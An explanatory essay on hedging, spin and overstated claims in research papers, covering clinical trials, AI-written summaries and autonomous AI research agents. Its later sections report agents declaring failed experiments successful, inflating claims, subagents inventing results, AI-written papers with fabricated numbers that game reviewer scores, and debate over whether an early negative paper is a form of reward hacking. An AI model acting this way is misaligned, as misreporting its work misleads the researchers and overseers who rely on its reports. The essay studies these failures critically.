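The linguist Ken Hyland described several uses of hedging in *Hedging in Scientific Research Articles* (1998). Some hedges, such as "generally" and "about half", make a statement more exact. Others, such as "may" and "possibly", express doubt about whether the statement is true. Authors also hedge to protect themselves in case they are wrong, and to leave readers room to disagree, as in "we suggest". Words that express certainty, such as "clearly" and "prove", are called boosters.

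Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, draws on Hyland to separate how well the evidence supports a claim from how strongly the author words it. The wording can be stronger or weaker than the evidence supports. For example, if M had won on 19 of the 20 datasets, "M may offer modest gains" would understate the evidence.

Adding "may" to a claim is a poor response to a failed test. Suppose a paper claims that method M improves accuracy, but M is more accurate on only 11 of 20 datasets. "M may improve accuracy" would be compatible with any result, including no improvement on any dataset. "M was more accurate on 11 of the 20 datasets" is more cautious, even without a hedge, because readers can work out that M was not more accurate on the other nine.

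### Caveats that change the conclusion

A caveat is informative if it names a condition and the conclusion has to change because of it. A caveat that an author could attach to any paper does neither. Here are two ways to qualify "M improves accuracy":

- "M may improve accuracy, although further research is needed to confirm these findings in other settings."
- "M did not show a general advantage over the baseline, winning on 11 of 20 datasets. It won on all five small ones, but we noticed this pattern after seeing the scores and have not tested it on new data."

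The first version has two hedges and could appear in a paper on almost any method. In the second, the author drops the original claim, states what remains of it, and explains how they found the pattern.

Other caveats fall between these two, and it helps to ask what each would do to the claim.

| Caveat in the paper on M | Effect on "M improves accuracy" |
|---|---|
| "Our results may not generalise to all settings" | None |
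| "We trained each method only once per dataset" | Some wins and losses may be luck, so small differences count for little |
| "All 20 datasets contain images" | Limits the claim to images |
| "The baseline won on nine datasets" | Removes the claim |

In *Constraints on Generality* (2017), the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper state the limits of its findings. Authors would say which people, materials and procedures they expect the result to hold for, and why. They would also say that they know of no reason for the result to depend on anything else. For M, the statement might be "We expect M to beat the baseline on image datasets with fewer than 5,000 training examples, whatever the type of image."

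Unlike "may not generalise", this statement can turn out to be wrong. If another team tested M on small sets of satellite images and M lost, the author could not reply that satellite images were always a special case. The statement makes the scope clear, but it doesn't show whether the limit of 5,000 came from the study's design or the author chose it because the favourable results fell below it.

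### Spin in clinical trials

*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2010) examines how medical researchers report trials whose main result is not significant. It defines spin as reporting strategies, "whatever their motive", that present the treatment as beneficial despite such a result, or that distract readers from it. This definition includes spin by authors who did not mean to mislead anyone.

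They examined 72 trials published in December 2006. *“Spin” in wound care research* gives their totals as 49 abstracts with spin (68%) and 44 main texts (61%). The breakdown in NEJM Clinician shows where in the articles it occurred:

| Part of the article | Share with spin |
|---|---|
| Title | 18% |
| Abstract, results | 38% |
| Abstract, conclusions | 58% |
| Main text, results | 29% |
| Main text, discussion | 43% |
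| Main text, conclusions | 50% |

Spin was least common in titles and in the results section of the main text, where authors have to report the numbers. It was most common in the conclusions of the abstract, where many doctors stop reading.

*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* gives Boutron's list of kinds of spin. One is to acknowledge that the main result was not significant but emphasise the treatment's benefit anyway, which can mislead readers even though the author has disclosed the failure.

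Later studies found similar rates. Kellia Chiu, Quinn Grundy and Lisa Bero reviewed 35 studies that had measured spin, and released the data as *Adjudicated dataset for “Spin” in published biomedical literature* (2017). They found spin in more than half of clinical trials, according to HealthDay's *Does Study Claim a Cure?* (2017). That figure can't be read as a rate for all trials, because many researchers use Boutron's definition of spin, which applies only when the main result is not significant.

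*Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* reports spin in 40 of 51 abstracts with a non-significant main result. The most common strategy in the results sections of these abstracts, found in 11, was to compare patients with their own earlier condition instead of with the control group. Only one emphasised a significant subgroup, so this may be one of the less common forms of spin in abstracts, at least in this field.

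Spin in an abstract can influence experts. In an experiment described in The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, 300 clinicians read an abstract of a cancer trial whose main result was not significant, half of them in a version with spin. Those who read that version rated the treatment as more beneficial, although many of the clinicians had run or reviewed trials.

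Peer review seems to add caveats without softening the claims. In *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations and strength of claims in randomized trial reports* (2019), Kerem Keserlioglu, Halil Kilicoglu and Gerben ter Riet used software to compare the submitted and published versions of 446 trial reports. The average number of sentences acknowledging a limitation rose from about 2.5 to 3.9, but hedging hardly changed. The software could not assess whether the new sentences were informative, and the study excluded rejected papers. Still, the pattern is consistent with authors responding to reviewers by adding to the limitations section and leaving the conclusions as they were.

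### AI summaries that broaden the claim

Language models tend to drop the conditions attached to findings when they summarise other people's research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity ("the drug is effective"), used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action.

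In March 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee had the six newer models summarise 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's summaries contained one. One prompt only asked for a summary, and another told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
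| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Every newer model tested both with and without a request for accuracy, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overgeneralized more in its summaries when asked to be accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt may have made them more likely, but they did not test this.

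They also recommend Claude for summaries, because no Claude version's summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. That is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 generalised conclusions, compared with 41 for ChatGPT-4.5. Their p-values were 0.064 and 0.047 respectively, so this small difference put them on opposite sides of the 5% threshold.

The measure is also strict enough to count changing "shedding was frequent" to "shedding is common" as a generalisation, though few readers would be misled. Some human writers avoid the problem, however. Expert summaries for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch* were not significantly broader than the articles they described, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of the same articles.

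Many of the broadened claims contained hedges. One abstract reported that, among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, those on aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than those on enoxaparin. In its summary, LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests" enoxaparin is more effective at preventing clots after these operations. It added a hedge but removed the 90-day limit and the reason for surgery, so the summary sounds more careful and covers more cases.

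All ten models are now several generations old. *Generics in science communication* includes a later one, DeepSeek-V3.1, and reports that language models rated broad scientific statements higher than both laypeople and experts did. That experiment measured ratings, not how often models write such statements, so it is only indirect evidence that newer models still write this way.

### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

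If researchers use language models to write their papers, the wording of abstracts may also have changed. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared 16,754 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release with 28,192 from after it, using a word list based on Hyland's. Hedges in the abstracts fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, or from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed at about 9.3 per 1,000.

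Jang and colleagues think that language models are removing expressions of doubt. This is plausible, but they compared papers from different periods rather than papers written with and without AI, and hedging may have been declining anyway. Thelwall cites a study of 2,652 articles in the journal *Science* that found a decline between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

The steady rate of assertive words is not good evidence that claims stayed equally strong. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which measures exaggeration in scientific papers, found that claims that were more overstated contained more words like "will", "fully" and "completely", but slightly fewer like "show" and "demonstrate". Jang and colleagues' list of assertive words consists mostly of the second kind. Counting words also cannot distinguish useful caveats from empty ones. For example, "we trained each method only once" is a useful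 caveat but contains no hedging words.

### Agents that declared success

Overstatement is a more serious problem when research agents produced the results themselves. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper with little human help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas, planned experiments and evaluated results, while Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote the code and the paper. Three attempts failed during the experiments or their evaluation. The fourth produced a paper, accepted by a conference for AI-written research, on why a method for detecting jailbreaks fails.

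The agents repeatedly reported success when the experiments had clearly failed. Trehan and Chopra trace this partly to the agents judging experiments by summary reports written during the run instead of the raw logs, so an optimistic summary became the evidence for the next step. In one case the system tested its hypothesis even though the baseline was performing 95% below published results. That made any comparison meaningless, so adding "may" to the conclusion would not have helped.

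The agents also inflated claims during writing. Claude Code called work "the first ever paper" in a field or claimed "seminal contributions", regardless of what the experiments had found. The researchers therefore edited the accepted paper with Claude Code in two rounds, the second to tone down its claims, so any restraint in the published version is partly due to the researchers' edits.

Trehan and Chopra suspect that training models to please users causes this optimism, but they did not test this. They had only four projects and did not count how often each failure occurred. Later models still misreport their work, though GPT-6-Astra did so less than the other agents in the Into the Unknown benchmark. Expert reviewers have called some other AI-written papers "heavily hedged", so excessive hedging is also a risk.

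### Measuring "scientific slop"

Checking whether a paper's parts fit together might be a better measure of its caution than counting hedges. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific slop as breakdowns in the reasoning that connects those parts. It compares 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers on similar problems and introduces six measures of slop, including how often later sections repeat earlier ones, whether any section refers to a table or section elsewhere in the paper, and whether the paper shows a concrete example of its data or results. Combined, the measures identified the AI-generated paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for the best detector based on word probabilities.

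None of the measures counts hedges or checks whether claims are stated more strongly than the results support. The measure of references between sections comes closest, because it counts a limitations section as unconnected if no other section mentions it. But an author could fix that by adding "see Limitations" to the introduction, without changing any claim.

Oh and colleagues also had AI editors revise the papers. The instructions for four of the five revision methods included "if evidence is missing, narrow the claim instead". The advice is sensible, but none of the six measures would show whether the editor had followed it.

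In one case, an invented example scored better than an honest caveat. The original paper reported only overall results and gave no examples. An editor that was told about the problem, but whose changes were not checked, invented an example about a falling rubber ball. This lowered the score for missing examples from 1 to 0, the best possible. The fifth method, in which a second model checks each change against the experiment records, rejected an invented example. The revised paper instead stated that its claims "rest on aggregate scores only", which lowered the score only to 0.5.

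Readers learn from the caveat that nobody inspected individual cases. But the score falls by half even if the paper's conclusions stay the same, so part of the improvement on this measure may come from admitting gaps without adjusting any claims.

### Fixing the claim before writing

In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose claim-locked reporting, a way to stop a model from inflating results as it writes. Software first turns the statistical results into a list of permitted claims, each with its evidence source, numbers, direction of effect and strongest allowed wording. A set of rules then checks for known risks and can lower a claim's permitted strength or ban the claim, but can never raise its strength. Finally, the software inserts the numbers and directions, and the language model writes only the linking text.

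Fan and colleagues illustrate this with brain scans of people with and without obesity. The first analysis found 10,041 connections between brain regions that differed between the groups. After adjusting for body mass index, which had defined the groups, only eight remained. A model writing freely could report the 10,041 as an effect of obesity. The locked claim includes both numbers, must use cautious wording and cannot include the phrase "independent obesity effect".

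They tested the system with two language models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on brain-scan results and 200 clinical trial results. The comparisons included free writing and a template in which the model chose the findings and software wrote them out.

| Measure | Free writing | Template | Claim-locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of numbers between repeated brain-scan reports | 32.3% | 61.1% | 98.5% |
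| Overlap of numbers between repeated trial reports | 74.7% | 79.5% | 100% |
| Strong sentences without a hedge, per brain-scan report | 2.95 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Trial reports that reversed the effect's direction, of those with a clear direction | 14 of 117 | 17 of 119 | 0 of 116 |

The high overlap is expected because the software inserts the same numbers every time, so the drop in strong sentences is more informative. With the risk rules switched off, the claim-locked reports averaged 1.40 strong sentences. Locking the claims therefore accounts for 0.85 of the total drop of 1.50 from the template, and the risk rules account for the other 0.65.

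However, the trial test left out every result with no significant difference, which is the most important case when results are disappointing. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that such results need a neutral category that forbids any suggestion that a treatment works, but they have not tested one. In the brain-scan test, the initial limit on wording depended on both the statistical result and an AI-assisted rating of how well earlier literature supported the claim.

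Locking the claim also cannot correct for selectively reported results. A suitable rule would forbid "M improves accuracy" if the report included all 20 of M's comparisons. The same rule would allow "M beats the baseline on small datasets" if the report included only the five small datasets, and every number in it would be correct.

### Checking the abstract against the caveats

A paper can inflate its claims in one section and hedge them in another. Thelwall used a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, to rate how strongly each section of about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, claims were weakest in the discussion and stronger in the abstract and conclusions. Nobody compared the ratings with human judgements, but the ratings fit Boutron's finding that spin was more common in the conclusions of abstracts than in the discussion.

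In M's case, the abstract might promise "substantial accuracy gains, especially when data are scarce". Eight pages later, the "Limitations" section might read "M did not consistently outperform the baseline on larger datasets, and the small-data results are exploratory." Most readers will remember the gains, even though the paper includes every fact they need.

A reader can test for this by taking each caveat literally and rewriting the abstract to match. If M did not consistently win on larger datasets, the abstract can't make a general claim of "substantial accuracy gains". If the small-data results are exploratory, "especially when data are scarce" should be presented as a pattern to test. The new abstract would be: "M did not show a general advantage over the baseline on 20 datasets. It won on all five small ones, but this result needs confirmation on new data." This conclusion differs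 from the published one, so the author has in effect retracted the main claim in the limitations section while leaving it in the abstract.

If none of a paper's caveats would change the wording of its abstract, the abstract may already account for them, they may be minor, or they may be too general to have consequences. Checking whether each caveat names a specific condition usually shows which explanation is right.

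An AI agent could run this check on its own draft. The reviewing model in Fujimura's wetland study did something similar, but it had the study's records as well as the text. Without such records, the check works only on weaknesses that the author chose to mention. An abstract can match the paper's caveats and still leave out the datasets where M did worse.

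## How review and revision turn a failed claim into a hedged negative paper

Repeated review can make a paper more accurate without improving the study behind it. The clearest examples are in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave two AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within hours, spent days revising, and submitted mostly negative papers full of caveats. The original papers' authors graded both submissions and rejected them.

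### How the shadow evaluations worked

Kirgis and colleagues use a method they call shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the same question as a human team without seeing that team's paper. The teams had submitted their papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model use tools and delegate work to subagents. Each agent had $3,000 of model credits, a separate budget for renting processors, and access to the web. The researchers set a deadline of 120 hours and later extended it to 144. They also fixed a software bug and asked for more readable final drafts, but gave no advice specific to either question.

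The agents could get feedback at any time. One subagent reviewed the paper using only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form, and three outside AI tools also reviewed drafts. The instructions reserved the first 48 hours for exploration so that the agents wouldn't rush to write, though a subagent could end this period early if it judged the exploration sufficient.

### The Personas run

The first question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A rival approach, activation steering, instead adjusts the model's internal signals as it runs.

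The agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. After five hours it had basic positive results from the first method, and it ignored the other two. It had hoped to show that training a model on a trait also changes behaviour the training did not cover. When an early test found no such effect, the agent dropped this claim and used much more computing power to repeat the negative finding on several larger models.

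The first blind review gave the draft 3 out of 10. The agent then ran stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for. When it also gave activation steering the same training budget as its own method, changing the weights no longer worked better, which overturned the paper's main claim. The agent declared the paper finished while still grading it below acceptance. With the extra day, it tried a new method in a nine-hour experiment, which failed. The agent had used just over a third of its credits.

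David Africa, one of the human paper's authors, graded the result 2 out of 6 ("Reject"). Africa thought the agent had chosen its traits and training data without good reason and had hedged its prose so much that it was hard to tell what it had done. In a progress report, Africa had already noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

### The TabPFN run

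The second question concerned TabPFN, a model that classifies the rows of a table after seeing some labelled examples, without further training. Its accuracy drops when new data differ too much from those examples, and users may not notice without correct labels to check against. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but ignores harmless changes, such as a change of scale. The alarm also had to use something specific to models like TabPFN.

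The agent tested six approaches, mostly on real tables that it had altered artificially, and rejected them all within 14 hours. It still had more than 100 hours left, but it never changed direction again. It stopped looking for a detector and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

Ten rounds of review and revision followed, and each ended in a "Weak Reject". A test on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, but the agent checked the test's statistics and found an error. The agent submitted the final draft with 59% of its credits unspent. Viet Nguyen, an author of the human paper, graded the draft 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

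The AI reviewers had noticed many of the problems that the human experts later raised:

| Problem | Human expert | Agent's own AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Personas: choice of traits | They looked hand-picked | They were "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personas: writing | Dense and heavily hedged | "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers" |
| TabPFN: negative claim | "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts | Six failed statistics do not establish that there is no advantage |
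| TabPFN: originality | Mostly repeats published methods | Largely confirms what researchers already believed |

### Why a caveat is the easier answer

The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds. Kirgis and colleagues write that the agents answered fundamental criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until they could call the papers "honest".

The same thing could happen to the paper on M, the training method from the earlier examples. Suppose the draft claims that M helps on small datasets, and a reviewer objects that the author trained each method only once. Training both methods ten times on all 20 datasets would take 400 runs. The author can instead add one sentence, "we trained each method once per dataset", and the reviewer can no longer complain that the author hid the problem. If the reviewer next objects that five small datasets are too few, the author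 can write "on the five datasets we studied". If the reviewer asks why M helps, the author can write "we make no claim about the cause".

The claim is now "On the five small datasets we studied, with one training run each, M scored higher, for reasons we did not investigate." This is true and hard to dispute, but the experiment is the same as in the first draft.

An author can always make a paper more accurate by cutting its claims like this. But conference reviewers also grade significance and originality, and a smaller claim usually scores lower on both. This may be why the agents' papers became more accurate but never scored above "Weak Reject".

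Kirgis and colleagues did not test this explanation or measure how much effort an agent saves by adding a caveat. Both agents had more than half their credits left, so money was not the constraint. The Personas agent ran demanding experiments in response to reviews, and one refuted its own main claim. But those experiments tested the existing claim more strictly and kept the hand-picked traits and small training sets. The TabPFN agent similarly reran experiments and added robustness checks but did not start over.

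The reviews may also have contributed. They listed fatal problems next to trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. One outside tool was much more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited those recommendations in their final reports.

In another run on the TabPFN question, most of the tokens, the units of text that a model processes, went into reviewing and writing the manuscript. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analysed this run by an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was apparently not the run that Nguyen graded. Manuscript work used 10.7 million of the 14.5 million tokens, while coming up with solutions used about 22,000. A language model assigned these categories and probably filed some thinking about solutions under other headings, but even ten times as many tokens would be under 2% of the total.

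The study of 446 trial reports found that human authors also add limitations in response to reviewers. An agent can go through many more rounds of review, with a reviewer that doesn't get tired of the same study.

Papers from Fujimura's system have a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. Two AI models that had not taken part in the research reviewed the five final papers twice each. On a five-point scale, they gave average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 2.6 and 2.0 for generality and 2.3 and 2.0 for clarity. These scores are consistent with revision protecting correctness by shrinking claims. But Fujimura's agents also narrowed their questions before getting results, and nobody scored versions of the papers that had skipped review.

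### When the negative claim goes too far

The TabPFN paper made two negative claims, which need very different support. One was that no detector can pick up a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answers if the inputs look the same as before. This claim needs no experiment, because without labels the detector receives the same kind of data whether or not the relation has changed.

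The other claim was that signals from inside TabPFN give a detector no advantage over methods that use only the model's predictions. The agent based this on a handful of signals that had failed. Nguyen called the step from those failures to "there are no signals we can use" a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen had also worked with these signals and agreed that they don't work, so the agent was probably right about them, but it had no evidence about any others.

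The agent made a larger claim while seeming to retreat, like an author who responds to M's failure by arguing that no such method can work. The original goal required only one signal that worked, but the new claim covers every signal anyone could extract from the model.

Nguyen praised the agent for documenting the paper's limitations and thought it sometimes overstated them, but the introduction still presented the general claim as a main contribution. Rewriting the introduction to match the limitations would have narrowed the claim to "the signals we tested gave no advantage".

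The paper also recommended a simple detector based on the model's confidence in its predictions. On artificially altered data, it scored 0.76, higher than two published detectors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On real changes in data, it scored only 0.60, and the agent did not run the published detectors there for comparison. According to Nguyen, the method was already in the literature.

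### How little a weak test can rule out

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose a researcher compares two groups of 10, and the true difference between them is half a standard deviation. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level will detect that difference only about 18% of the time. The researcher needs about 64 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

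With groups of 10, a null result is therefore almost as likely when the effect is real (82%) as when there is no effect (95%). A reader who thought the effect had a 50% chance of being real should lower that estimate only to about 46%. With groups of 64, a null result should lower it to about 17%.

Repeating weak tests on different ideas doesn't help much. If all six of an agent's approaches worked, and each had an independent test with 18% power, all six tests would still miss the effect about 30% of the time. An agent that rejects each idea after one small test can run out of good ideas within hours. Kirgis and colleagues describe the agents' experiments as underpowered, though they give no power calculations. They also point out that each agent tested its most ambitious idea first, so quick rejections pushed it towards its weakest one.

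A test can also have enough data but be unable to produce the effect. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The Personas agent trained models on only the style of such examples and found no wider misbehaviour. Africa thought this could be a significant finding because it goes against what researchers expect. But Africa also suspected that the result came largely from the agent's small, home-made training sets, since emergent misalignment is hard to produce even under good conditions. To help settle this, the agent could run a positive control by training a model on the harmful examples themselves, using the same amount of data. If that model showed no wider misbehaviour either, the null result would be very weak evidence that style has no effect.

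Researchers who want to show that a difference is negligible can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference just as large in the other direction. If both are significant at the 5% level, any difference is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

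Suppose M's average gain over the baseline on the 20 datasets is 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.4. The 90% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. If only a gain of 1 point or more would matter, the author can report that the two methods perform equally well for practical purposes. If half a point would matter, the experiment has not settled the question. The author should choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could adjust it until the test passes.

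Equivalence tests also show when an experiment is too small to support a negative claim. With 10 observations per group, the 90% interval extends about 0.78 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. If the equivalence margin is half a standard deviation, even an observed difference of zero is inconclusive. The researcher would need about 70 observations per group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when there is truly no difference.

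A successful equivalence test would have supported the claim that the signals the TabPFN agent tried had no useful advantage, but not the same claim about other signals.

### Was this a kind of cheating?

The agents were in some ways more scrupulous than their observers had expected. Before the experiment, seven of the surveyed collaborators predicted that at least one agent would p-hack or report results selectively. Kirgis and colleagues read the model's raw outputs and all the code the agents had saved, and found no significant reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is measured). The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Nguyen called the paper's honesty "commendable".

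The agents also had to submit a paper, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may have encouraged a negative one. A human researcher could have put the project aside or spent the remaining four days on another idea. The agents could also have tried another idea, since they had the time and could start subagents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely used subagents for this.

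Some of the coauthors argued that settling early on a negative result is similar to reward hacking. The comparison has some force, because the agents had to produce a finished paper and a negative result let them do so without solving the problem they had been given. Kirgis and colleagues replied that, in this experiment, reward hacking would mean deceiving the reviewer into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result. The agents did not do this, and their scores stayed low.

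The agents are clearly innocent by that definition, but only because it leaves out unsupported negative results. The claim that no internal signal can help was unsupported, and it was convenient for an agent that had run out of ideas, but that doesn't show that the agent chose it for convenience. The agent's motive is also unclear in its check of the result that seemed to reverse its finding. The check found a real error, but it isn't clear that the agent would have looked as hard for one in a result that agreed with its paper.

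An experiment could separate the explanations by giving agents credit for submitting a plain list of failed attempts. Agents that wrote negative papers only because they had to write something would probably submit the list instead. An agent that still argued that the task was impossible would have a problem judging evidence.

The coauthors also disagree about why the agents failed to change course. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents stuck to their early conclusions and could not use feedback well.

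### The rerun and newer models

To check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. The agent had the same time limit and $3,000 budget. Whenever it stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the PDF, and the agent resumed work with that review.

This agent also ran underpowered experiments, made no novel contribution and reported a negative finding, and its AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts. It did better at finding and using a dataset with a real change in the data. It also registered its hypotheses. But it spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. So an agent can end up with a weak negative paper whether it leaves most of its budget unspent or uses it all.

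Five runs on two questions are very little evidence, and two of the runs were pilots with the model's extended reasoning switched off. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate on self-improving AI, and say they want the core team to include critics of their views in future. They released the expert reviews so that others could judge for themselves. The reviews contain specific objections, many of which the agents' own reviewers had also raised, so bias is unlikely to explain both rejections.

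Kirgis and colleagues planned further rounds with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but appear not to have published any as of early December 2026. The closest evidence on newer models comes from the Into the Unknown benchmark, where scientists set the conditions for success before the agents started. GPT-6-Astra, the strongest agent Lee and colleagues tested, did better on integrity than GPT-5.6-Sol, but it missed required scientific targets in nine of its 15 papers, compared with six for GPT-5.6-Sol. Newer models may therefore be reporting shortfalls more honestly without having fewer of them, though 15 tasks are too few to be sure.

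More time may not help either. Lee and colleagues found no sign that an agent's longer runs scored better than its shorter ones. However, harder tasks probably take longer, which could hide a benefit.

### Other pipelines

Some systems are set up so that a failed idea rarely becomes a negative paper. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published method and makes up to 50 attempts to improve on it. The system moves on to further experiments and writing once an attempt beats the original. Miyai and colleagues admit that some of these improvements may be due to luck, and the chance of a lucky success grows with every attempt.

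Jr. AI Scientist then revises its paper three times in response to comments, including some from AI reviewers. The experiments are over by this stage, so if a reviewer asks for more evidence, the writing agent can admit that it has none, cut the claim, or make something up. Miyai and colleagues list fabricated descriptions and the gaming of review scores among the risks they encountered. For one of the three published methods, they chose a paper that an AI reviewer had scored 6 over two scored 6.25 and 6.5, because the higher-scoring papers contained more invented numbers and claims. A reviewer who sees only the text can therefore give higher scores to papers with more inventions, though this comparison doesn't show that the reviewers' comments caused them.

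A negative paper can also be what the reviewers want. Three papers by The AI Scientist entered blind review at a 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invited papers about promising methods that fail. One scored high enough for acceptance, but the system's developers withdrew it, as they had agreed to do in advance. It reported that a training penalty meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways had not worked as hoped, which suited the workshop well. The shadow papers were judged by the standards of a main conference, with questions that required a working method. One high enough score out of three at a workshop for negative results is therefore weak evidence that the same kind of paper would succeed elsewhere.

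*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) is designed to deal with failure before the writing begins. After the experiments, three agents debate the results: one looks for strong findings, one questions their significance and one checks the methods. The system then proceeds if the evidence supports the hypothesis, or refines the experiment if the results are weak but the direction seems sound. If the approach is fundamentally flawed, it records the failure and switches to a new hypothesis.

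This forces a decision that the shadow agents kept avoiding. But the TabPFN agent had also pivoted five times in its first 14 hours, each time after a weak test, and a rule for when to pivot is only as reliable as the test it uses. Frequent pivots also give the system more chances to find a lucky result, so readers need to see the failures it recorded. Liu and colleagues did not measure the effect of the pivot step separately. When they removed the whole repair system, the number of topics with a completed paper fell from all ten to six.

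They did compare human guidance at different stages. Each set-up covered ten topics, though some produced no valid paper.

| When people gave guidance | Valid papers | Average quality (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 4.0 |
| Before the experiments only | 8 | 4.3 |
| After the experiments only | 6 | 5.1 |
| At key points before and after | 8 | 7.3 |

Late guidance helped match the claims to the results, but it could not supply results that the experiments had not produced. In one case, the system was comparing eight ways of choosing a model from a small sample. Without human help, it wrote a complete paper reporting that all eight had exactly zero bias. An automatic check approved the numbers because they matched the logs, but the experiment was broken and gave the same output for every method. With guidance, the system first checked that the methods could produce different results, and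 its new experiment found differences between them.

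## What a reviewer can tell from the paper alone

The shadow agents' own reviewer saw only a PDF, and many human reviewers see little more. A reviewer, human or AI, who has the paper but not the code, data or run log can check whether a narrowed claim matches the printed results. It is much harder to tell whether the author chose the claim because of those results, and sometimes a reviewer asked for the change.

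### What human reviewers ask for and check

In *Where is my theoretical framework?*, Weiss, Doden and colleagues (2026) describe reviewers in psychology and management who push authors to replace the theory behind a study after the results are in. One scholar they interviewed adopted a reviewer's theory because "it kind of fit and I didn't want to risk rejection". Readers of such an article see a hypothesis that seems to follow from a theory the author had not thought of when planning the study. All five of the paper's authors had been through something similar, but they don't report how common it is.

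In medicine, editors and reviewers seem to rarely ask openly for a change to the main outcome. Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, surveyed trial authors published in 18 leading journals, and 258 of 893 replied. Only eight said that an editor or reviewer had asked them to change or clarify the main outcome, and only two of those described a real change. Requests for extra analyses were much more common: 94 authors received them and 83 complied, but only 22 said that the published article identified the analyses as unplanned. When a reviewer sees a null result and asks for a subgroup analysis, readers may not know that the analysis was chosen after the result was seen.

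The same survey's results on wording are more encouraging. Of the 60 authors whom editors or reviewers asked to change their conclusions, 53 had to make them more cautious and two had to make them stronger. However, all these authors had published their trials, so the survey does not show what reviewers told authors whose papers they rejected.

Kepes, Keener and colleagues (2022), in *Questionable research practices among researchers in the most research-productive management programs*, write that editors and reviewers occasionally ask authors to change or drop unsupported hypotheses. They compared dissertations with the resulting articles and found that prestigious journals had a higher share of hypotheses that authors may have added after seeing the results. The most selective journals should have had fewer of these hypotheses if reviewers could spot them and objected to them, so either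 reviewers could not spot them or they preferred the papers with them.

Reviewers of clinical trials can look up the trial's plan in a public registry, but most don't. In *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013) surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed a trial, and only 232 (34%) had checked its registration. Among those who hadn't, the most common reasons were that the manuscript gave no registration number (34%) and that they lacked time (33%). Thirteen assumed the journal had already checked.

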